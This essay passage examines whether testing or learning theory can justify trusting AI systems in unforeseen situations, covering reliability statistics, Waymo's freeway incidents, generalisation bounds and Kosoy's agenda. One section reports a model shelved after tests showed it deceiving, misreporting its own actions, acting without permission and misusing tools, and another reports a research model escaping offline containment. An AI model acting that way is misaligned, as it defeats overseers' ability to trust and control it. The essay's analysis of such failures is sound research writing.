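Testers can account for other situations by including them in the right proportion, if they know what those situations are and roughly how often they occur. They can't do this for a change that nobody listed. The rule of three therefore limits the failure rate for fresh draws from the situations already tested and for listed changes that were sampled properly, but not for any other changes.

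### One failure in a billion hours

Even when the tests match the uses perfectly, showing that a system is reliable enough can take too long to be practical. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single unit.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

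Fixing bugs as they are found reduces failures quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because common failures show up first. Butler and Finelli estimated how long this process would take, using data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each remaining bug caused failures about a quarter as often as the one before. The program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

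These numbers depend on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check each answer. Still, a system that makes a few large decisions could be much easier to test than a flight computer, if testers can produce enough realistic cases for it to decide.

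Another option might be to have a second system watch the first, but the two systems' misses tend to be related. If they were unrelated, and each system missed one case in 10,000, both would miss the same case only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that different versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Presumably programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. To prove that two systems fail independently at very low rates, testers would have to wait for joint failures, which takes as long as the test they were trying to avoid. An AI monitor and the model it watches probably share at least as many blind spots as those program versions did, when developers have trained both on similar data.

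Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after examining more kinds of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these often fell short of the requirement by several powers of ten. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, even though it recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

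In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but testers then have to ask whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. If that falls short of the requirement, people can refuse to deploy the system, deploy it with limited confidence, or lower the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini want people to treat lowering the requirement openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence.

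The safety record of aeroplanes is awkward for the pessimists. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, agrees that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, though he recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned its one-in-a-billion requirement into a claimed fact. A system can therefore be very safe even if nobody could demonstrate it beforehand, which is good evidence that people can manage without statistical proof. It is weaker evidence that they can manage without understanding the system, because engineers wrote flight software to a specification and could read every line. Nobody designs the internal workings of an evolved circuit or a trained network that way.

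### Driverless taxis on the freeway

Waymo has much more evidence from real use than most developers of decision-making systems. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%.

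*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) describes an outside study that also supports this view of the cars' safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police. The exception was Austin, where Waymo was still testing and did slightly worse than human drivers, but Waymo's own figures, which now cover more miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both comparisons include drunk and tired human drivers, so they don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver. The record is still strong evidence that the cars drive well on city streets.

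This evidence is much less informative about freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and the company only began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists six cases in Phoenix the following April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

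Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The updated software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures known in advance and made it easier for remote staff to help. Every driverless vehicle had the update by June 29, and freeway rides resumed gradually from late July.

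On November 5 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (quoted in Land Line, 2026, *California to Waymo*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

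The crash figures and the ban are compatible. The cars can have a very low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles and still handle one uncommon situation badly. The November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to a count of crashes. The department was judging what might happen when a car drives among people working on the road.

Roadworks are a foreseeable hazard, and by November Waymo had already made a repair to how its cars handled them. The failure came back after this targeted correction, which makes the case more damaging to the view in one way. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Each repair is meant to improve the system, but it also produces a slightly different system with a much shorter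 record. If the repaired cars pass 100 closures without entering one, their true entry rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three. For a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week, that could mean 30 entries a week.

Someone who favours testing and correction can fairly reply that the process worked. People noticed the incidents, the company and then the state took the cars off the freeway, and nobody was hurt. Reimer points out that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble, so humans were already part of the system. This seems right as a defence of the whole arrangement, but it gives much less reason to expect the next release to handle another closure.

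### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. In tests of whether it followed human intent, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

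Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Tests are most useful for showing that a system isn't ready. A handful of failures can be enough for that, whereas showing that a system almost never fails may take millions of clean trials. OpenAI's rough standard was enough to show that a system wasn't ready. But the fault it revealed is troubling for anyone who relies on correction, because people who supervise a system partly through its own reports will miss some of its mistakes if the reports are wrong.

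Monitoring during training had a more mixed result in the same month. An OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot on the internet. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. The monitor detected a breach that containment had failed to prevent, but whether a delay of two and a half hours is short enough depends on what a system could do in that time.

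### Mistakes that cannot be corrected

Repairing failures after they happen means accepting at least one failure of each kind. That is reasonable when an oscillator stops, and perhaps when an empty taxi ends up in a closed lane, but not when the first failure could kill a great many people or leave nobody able to make the correction. Soares and Fallenstein are mainly concerned with systems whose first failure might be that severe.

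Supporters of testing have two replies. One is that developers can release a system in stages, so that its early mistakes happen where they do less harm. Waymo, for instance, drove on streets before it took passengers on freeways. This limits the damage at each stage, but the freeway incidents show that a good record at one stage may be weak evidence about the next. The other reply is that serious problems give warnings. Dewey expected some informative failures to come early, in weaker systems, but granted that others would appear only in very capable ones. Experience with weaker systems can't show how many of these later failures there are.

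Waiting for a theory before deploying a system, as some critics would recommend, also carries risks. If Waymo's figures are right, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes had the company kept its cars off city streets until somebody could prove how they would behave everywhere. Littlewood and Strigini advise deciding openly how much risk is acceptable. That makes sense for cars, because one crash is terrible but limited and the alternative is a human driver with a known record. The advice is much harder to apply when nobody can say how bad the worst failure would be.

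A rare mistake may also go unnoticed for a long time. Aspirin, which doctors used successfully long before they knew how it worked, is an example. They had given it to children for decades before they connected it, around 1980, with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that can follow a viral infection. Cases fell sharply once doctors and parents stopped using aspirin for such infections, but the correction came too late to protect the children who had already fallen ill.

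With AI, people may also be unable to recognise a mistake even when they examine it, in which case testing is of little use. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it and give up a large range of things the system might do for them.

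Several of the prosaic proposals listed by AISafety.info are meant to solve this problem. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Each round is supposed to improve the judgement that guides the training.

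Researchers can test these methods now by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. If the judge usually reaches the right answer, they have good reason to keep developing the method. But they can only score it on questions that someone can answer, so they have to assume it works as well on questions that nobody can.

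## The view that theorems about the learning process can justify the expectation

Anyone who trusts a method beyond the cases it has been tested on is making an assumption. Learning theorists state such assumptions explicitly and prove what follows from them. Most of their theorems consider a procedure that chooses a rule after seeing some examples, and put a limit on how badly that rule can do on examples the procedure hasn't seen.

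### Counting the rules

Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of candidate rules, each of which labels a machine "faulty" or "sound". The learner receives *m* correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from one source, and picks a rule that gets them all right. How often will this rule be wrong on new machines from the same source?

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. As in the calculation behind the rule of three, a particular bad rule gets *m* examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If *H* contains |*H*| rules, the chance that any bad rule at all fits the examples is below:

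|*H*| × e^(−εm)

Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most:

ε = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *m*

If writing down a rule takes 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 693. With 100,000 examples and δ at 0.01, the error rate is at most (693 + 4.6) ÷ 100,000, or about 0.7%.

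Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) calls this kind of result *probably approximately correct* learning. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. For a single rule fixed before seeing the data, ln|*H*| is zero, and with δ at 0.05 the formula becomes the rule of three. Choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules after seeing the data therefore takes about 230 times as many examples as testing one rule, a small increase relative to the number of rules.

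The bound assumes that some rule in *H* is always right. Without this assumption, theorists can still limit the gap between a rule's error on the examples and its true error, but the limit is looser, about 5.9 percentage points in the same example. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, and this assumption is much harder to drop.

### Bounds for neural networks

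Counting the possible rules gives no useful bound for a large neural network. A network with a billion adjustable parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. With 100,000 examples, the formula gives an upper bound of about 111,000 on its error rate, which theorists call *vacuous* because no error rate can be higher than 1.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds replace the count with a prior, a probability *P* that someone assigns to each rule before seeing the data. Training then produces a second set of probabilities, *Q*, concentrated on rules that fit. With probability at least 1 − δ:

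average error under *Q* ≤ average training error under *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) ÷ 2*m*)

The term KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the probabilities from the prior. If training settles on a single rule to which the prior gave probability 2⁻ᵇ, this term is *b* × ln 2. If the prior favours networks with short descriptions, the term depends on how far someone can compress the trained network. If it compresses to 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples again limit the gap to about 5.9 percentage points, even if the uncompressed network has billions of parameters.

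In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to large language models in 2024. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most of these results apply to a randomised, compressed or rounded version of the network. The bound for the language model LLaMA 2, for instance, covers a copy with every parameter rounded to 2 bits, and may not hold for the original.

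*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens bounds for optimised prompts by using more informative priors. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models that learn by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade answers, using an inequality that gives tighter results than the alternatives the paper considers. Still, "non-vacuous" is a weak standard, since it means only that a bound is better than no bound.

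A developer can usually estimate a finished network's error rate better by testing it on 10,000 examples held back from training than by using these bounds. The test needs no prior, and its result applies to the network itself. The bounds seem more useful for explaining why a network with enough parameters to memorise its training data can still do well on new data. Both methods cover only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data.

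### When the situations change

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound for a rule that people train in one set of situations and use in another. For any rule *h* in the class:

new error of *h* ≤ old error of *h* + ½*d* + *J*

*J* is the lowest total of old and new error that any one rule in the class achieves. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference, for any pair of rules in the class, between how often the two give different labels in the old situations and how often they do so in the new ones.

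*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sketches the proof, which compares *h* with the best joint rule. In the new situations, *h* can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often in the new situations than in the old ones, and in the old ones they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

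Suppose a rule diagnoses machines by their sound and is wrong 2% of the time in the old factory. If ½*d* is 10% and the best joint rule is wrong 1% of the time in each factory, the rule is wrong at most 2% + 10% + 1% + 1% = 14% of the time in the new one. Now suppose every recording from the new factory has a background hum, and no recording from the old factory does. If the class contains two rules that disagree exactly when the hum is present, they disagree on every recording from the new factory and none from the old, so ½*d* is 1 and the bound is above 100%.

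The same thing happens whenever a pair of rules in the class can easily distinguish the two sources in this way. A useless bound is no evidence that the rule will fail, since the hum might be harmless. But the theorem is most informative about changes so slight that the learner could hardly detect them, while a driverless car most needs justification for obvious changes, such as the change from city streets to a freeway.

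Developers can sometimes shrink *d* by training a network to represent its inputs in a way that hides the difference between the factories. This doesn't necessarily help, because even two sources with identical inputs may have no rule that works for both, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains. Estimating *J* also requires correct labels from the new situations, which people lack beforehand. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that two worlds can look identical in the old situations but require different answers in the new ones. Training only on the old data therefore can't guarantee a low error in both worlds.

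One response is to let the learner reject new cases. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases, and either returns a rule with low error or rejects the batch. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient methods for some small networks, such as those with one hidden layer, that require no assumptions about how the new inputs are distributed. This improves on listing possible changes in advance, because the learner can reject a batch that nobody foresaw. However, the learner still can't detect a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same.

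Another approach is to limit the size of the change. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls for a bound that adds a penalty to the training error, based on the size of the shift and the complexity of the rule. In a simple case, if a rule's expected loss rises by at most 0.02 per degree and the new temperatures differ by 5 degrees on average, the loss rises by at most 0.1. This covers any pattern of temperatures, including those nobody listed in advance, as long as the average difference is no more than 5 degrees. But someone has to choose or estimate the limit and choose what to measure, and a limit on temperature changes doesn't protect against other kinds of change.

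Training on several sources only partly solves this. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses several training sets to infer a set of possible sources, and extends the classical bounds to that set. The extended bounds give good reason for confidence about a factory that resembles a mixture of those already seen, but much less about one unlike any of them. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of how models learn useful representations, calls generalising to a new distribution "extremely hard, both in theory and in practice".

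### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that examples alone can't justify a prediction about unseen cases. Suppose there are eight inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of five and must predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three, and all of them fit what the learner saw.

Whatever the learner predicts, one of these completions makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The total is 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 correct predictions out of 24. Averaged equally over the completions, the learner is right half the time, and so is a learner that deliberately predicts the opposite. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that, with *k* possible labels, every learner's average error on unseen inputs is (*k*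 − 1) ÷ *k*.

This rules out a learner that beats guessing when all labellings are equally likely, but it does not show that learning is impossible in a world with structure. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 8, and the label is known to be 0 up to some point and 1 after it. If the learner has seen that 1, 3 and 4 have the label 0 and that 6 and 8 have the label 1, then 2 must be 0 and 7 must be 1. Only 5 is uncertain, so the assumption has cut the possible labellings of the three unseen numbers from eight to two.

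Averaging equally over all labellings is also a strange way to represent the world, because almost all labellings are patternless. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 strings of a given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical importance depends on whether real problems also lack patterns, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn simple data. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes machine learning hopeless. But "the label is 0 up to some point" is a claim about the world, and five examples can't prove it, because they also fit the rule "0 up to 4, then 1, except that 7 is 0".

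### Regret and mistakes that last

The bounds so far apply to labelling, but a system that acts also affects what it sees next. Theorists usually judge such a system by its regret over a class of environments. A *minimax-regret* policy minimizes the largest regret across that class.

The maintenance robot had a regret of 0.3 if it always attempted repairs while the engineers were nearby, and 0.4 if it always fetched an engineer after they had moved. If it doesn't know whether they have moved, it can fetch an engineer with probability 3/7 and attempt the repair otherwise, which gives it a regret of about 0.17 whether or not they have moved.

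It can do better still if it faces many faults and sees whether each attempt works. For simple choices like this, some learning methods have a total regret that grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of attempts. If total regret were exactly √*T*, it would be 100 after 10,000 attempts, or 0.01 per attempt, and 1,000 after a million attempts, or 0.001 per attempt. The guarantee holds for any fixed pair of success rates, including ones that nobody thought of, and is about as close as learning theory comes to an answer for unanticipated situations.

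But the robot learns by making mistakes and then trying again. Suppose instead that it faces two buttons and its first press is irreversible. One button gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0 forever. The robot cannot find out beforehand which is which. If it presses the left button with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* steps is (1 − *p*) × *T* when the left button is the good one, and *p* × *T* when the right one is. At least one of these is *T*/2 or more, so no policy can do well in both environments, however long it runs.

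Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion who works on AI alignment, calls such irreversible outcomes *traps*. The standard regret bounds assume there are none, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about mistakes that people can't correct. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can consult a mentor. It proves that, in general, any method either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

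Small risks of catastrophe accumulate. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret, not just regret per step, to approach zero as runs get longer. Its basic method is to ask for help whenever the current state is too far from those the system has already asked about. This makes more precise the hope that a system will check with people in unfamiliar situations, but someone still has to define "far". A car that mistakes roadworks for open road might judge the situation familiar and drive in without asking.

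Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, bases a research agenda on this. He argues that shifts are inevitable in general settings and that nobody can write a reward function in advance that suits all of them, so systems should instead detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously. But sometimes no cautious action is safe. For example, if the robot had limited time to choose between the two buttons, and waiting counted as pressing the bad one, it could not avoid the choice by doing nothing.

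### Kosoy's programme

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out a plan for a mathematical theory of agents, with guarantees that hold in every environment satisfying stated assumptions. AIXI lacks such guarantees. It does best on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one, and a good average doesn't ensure that it does well in ours. Kosoy takes some encouragement from the fact that people, whom evolution selected for gathering berries and running away from lions, can also design rockets.

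Kosoy argues that proofs would reduce doubt to doubt about the assumptions, as they do in cryptography. That would be a great improvement on a long chain of informal steps, any of which could be wrong. This view also explains why she regards traps as a problem to solve instead of a reason to give up on guarantees. One of her proposals is to start from actions that people know to be safe and use what the system learns from them to discover more safe actions.

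Even without traps, an environment that is easy to describe can be very slow to learn. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets a reward only after typing the correct password, and starts again after each wrong attempt. A 30-bit password has about a billion possible values, so the agent needs around 500 million attempts on average. No mistake is permanent, and a short program describes the whole environment, but a guarantee that takes effect only after 500 million attempts has little practical use.

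Ordinary guarantees also share AIXI's assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and the consequences can be bad when it isn't. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes an agent that watches a sequence of coin tosses and assumes that they are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias. The sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After each long run of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of about two-thirds, just as a longer run of tails begins. More data never fixes this, because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the pattern.

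### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of these distributions, with no claim about which is more likely. For example, it might specify how a car responds to its brakes but leave open what other drivers will do, so it can be true even if nobody could describe the whole world. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set is highest.

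Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and for each, both answers are equally likely. A powerful predictor chooses which one to ask, and the person who answers may bet on being right, winning $1.10 if they are and losing $1 if they aren't. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes his answer is independent of the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But the predictor knows the truth and how Bob would answer, and it picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how the predictor chooses and judges the bet by its worst case, which is a loss, so she refuses.

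Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that agents can learn some classes of incomplete hypotheses. The environment may change its behaviour from round to round, and even respond to the agent's past actions, as long as it stays within what a true hypothesis allows. In two special cases, the regret still grows roughly with √*T*. Their methods are not computationally efficient, and they measure regret against the best *guaranteed* reward, which is a weaker standard than the reward of the best policy for the actual environment. If, under a hypothesis, every action could end in disaster, the guaranteed reward is very low, and an agent can reach it without doing anything useful.

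Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the 70% lever also had some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

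When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs and had a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, but a Bayesian agent with the right probability did exactly as well. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, the same as pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world. A Bayesian agent with the right probability had a median regret of 0.4.

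Aryal and colleagues had also put the trap into the agent's set of hypotheses. The experiment shows that an agent can be robust to a danger of unknown probability if that danger is among its hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a danger missing from them. Infra-Bayesianism could cover a missing danger in principle, if some true hypothesis in the agent's class were broad enough to allow for the danger and specific enough to guide action. Finding such hypotheses for the real world may be almost as hard as describing the world in full. So far, the agent handles only small problems with no lasting states, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

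*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* raises the related objection that researchers would have to rule out strange failures directly before they could hope to prove a regret bound. If so, the proof would come at the end of the safety work and could not replace it. Kosoy could fairly reply that trying to prove a bound is a good way to learn which failures to rule out. Traps are an example, since nobody can prove the usual bound without noticing them.

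### Which solution training finds

The bound at the start holds for whichever rule the learner picks, as long as the rule fits the examples. But the choice matters a great deal when two rules fit equally well and differ in new situations. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, helps to predict which kind of solution learning will favour.

A model is *singular* if, roughly, many settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model predicts *a* × *b* × *x* from an input *x*, and the right answer is always zero. Any setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form a cross instead of a single point. Watanabe's *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly perfect settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. λ is 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters but ½ for this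 one, so this model behaves as if it were simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

With *m* examples, Bayesian learning gives a region of parameter settings a weight of roughly:

e^(−*m* × *L*) × *m*^(−λ)

Here *L* is the average loss of the best settings in the region. Learning eventually favours more accurate solutions. Between two equally accurate ones, it favours the one with the lower coefficient, by about ten billion to one if the coefficients differ by 2 and there are 100,000 examples.

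If two solutions are equally accurate, the learner will almost certainly pick the one that is simpler in this sense, whether that is "the bearing is worn" or a shortcut such as "the recording has a hum". This could therefore help or hurt in a new situation. The theory helps explain the choice, but the coefficient depends on the model and the training situations, so a solution with a low coefficient may still fail elsewhere.

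*You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's structure, notes that the theory is also limited because most of its results are about Bayesian learning. Developers instead train networks by many small adjustments, which need not end at the settings that are most probable under Bayesian learning. In experiments, the theory has nevertheless been a useful guide to how structure develops in real networks. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, expresses the hope that understanding such influences will give developers ways to control them. It also says that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

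Watching the whole training process would not be enough either, because one also has to know something about the new situations. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) holds the training run and the correct answers fixed, changes only the situations in which the model is evaluated, and gives conditions under which the model is accurate in one set of situations and inaccurate in another. It also constructs simple linear examples in which even a complete record of training does not determine how long the model will take to reach a given accuracy in the new situations.

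### From a procedure to one system

Suppose all the assumptions of the first bound hold, so that with 99% probability the learner returns a rule with an error rate of at most 0.7%. The 99% applies to the procedure, since any one finished rule either meets the 0.7% limit or doesn't. If 1,000 teams each drew their own examples and followed the procedure, we would expect up to about 10 of them to get a worse rule, and their training results wouldn't show which teams those were.

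This part of the gap is easy to narrow, because reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion raises the limit on the error rate only from 0.70% to 0.71%. Someone who accepted the assumptions could then be nearly as confident about one system as about the procedure. Soares and Fallenstein's demand for a theory of "that algorithm, specifically" would still be hard to meet, because the theorem is often about a different system. For example, a bound for a copy of LLaMA 2 with 2-bit parameters doesn't apply to the model people use, and neither do results about Bayesian learning apply to networks trained in other ways.

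The mismatch is clearest for Layzell's circuits. Applying the first bound requires counting rules that always respond to the same input in the same way. One of his wirings oscillated or stayed silent depending on the order in which the PC had set the switches. Each wiring was a string of limited length, so there were only finitely many, but to count the rules Layzell would also have had to know everything besides the wiring that affected what the circuit did.

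## What natural selection shows about coping with novelty

Kosoy is encouraged that people can design rockets although evolution selected them for much simpler tasks. But many other evolved animals do badly as soon as their surroundings change. Economists and biologists have tried to explain when selection favours animals that can cope with new conditions and when it favours animals that follow rules that work only in the old ones.

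### Valuing outcomes instead of fixing responses

In principle, an animal could inherit a fixed response to every choice it will face. The economist Arthur Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares the biological cost of this with the cost of inheriting values. If an animal meets *N* foods two at a time, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs. At a cost of *d* for each response, fixed responses cost:

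*d* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

Giving each food a value costs *c* per food, plus a fixed cost *C* for the ability to pick the higher value:

*C* + *c* × *N*

Suppose *c* and *d* are both 1 and *C* is 1,000. With 10 foods, the total for the fixed responses is 45, far below the 1,010 for the values. With 100 foods, the total for the fixed responses is 4,950, well above the 1,100 for the values.

This explains how an animal might cope with many options, but not with new ones. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson represents novelty as a bandit problem. An animal repeatedly chooses between two options, such as feeding grounds. Each ground yields varying amounts of food, with probabilities that may be new to the whole species. The amount of food determines how fast the animal produces offspring, and this relationship has been stable long enough for selection to act on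 it.

An inherited preference for one of the two feeding grounds would be useless, since the ground that was better for the animal's ancestors may now be worse. But the animal can inherit a utility for each amount of food, equal to the rate of offspring that amount supports. It then needs only a simple rule, such as trying both grounds now and then and otherwise choosing the one with the higher average utility so far. Over enough choices, these averages approach the true expected rates of offspring, so the animal ends up at the better ground whatever the probabilities are.

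Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that does as well as possible for all probabilities must be equivalent to using this utility function. For example, suppose 1 unit of food supports an offspring rate of 1, and 4 units support a rate of 2. One feeding ground always yields 1 unit, while another yields 4 units 40% of the time and otherwise nothing. An animal that valued food by its weight would choose the second ground, because it yields 1.6 units on average, but would have 20% fewer offspring there than at the first.

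Like the regret bounds for simple repeated choices, this result holds even for probabilities that nobody has ever encountered. In an experiment Robson describes, great tits choosing between two sources with unknown chances of success came within 5% of the highest possible payoff. But the model assumes that the animal gets many attempts and that food still affects it as it affected its ancestors. If a new food is poisonous, the animal's inherited utility for it is wrong, and learning where to find more of it makes the animal worse off.

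The model also shows only what selection would favour under its assumptions, not that our preferences evolved this way. Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking those ideas into account gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

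### Why animals want food and sex

Evolution favors animals that leave more offspring, yet animals also value food. One reason is that no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each once and then commits to whichever did better picks B, the worse option, a third of the time.

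An animal born with a preference for A always chooses correctly. It has 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for one that experiments, and that advantage would double the number of its descendants relative to the experimenter's in about ten generations. The inherited preference effectively replaces one animal's experience with that of thousands of ancestors.

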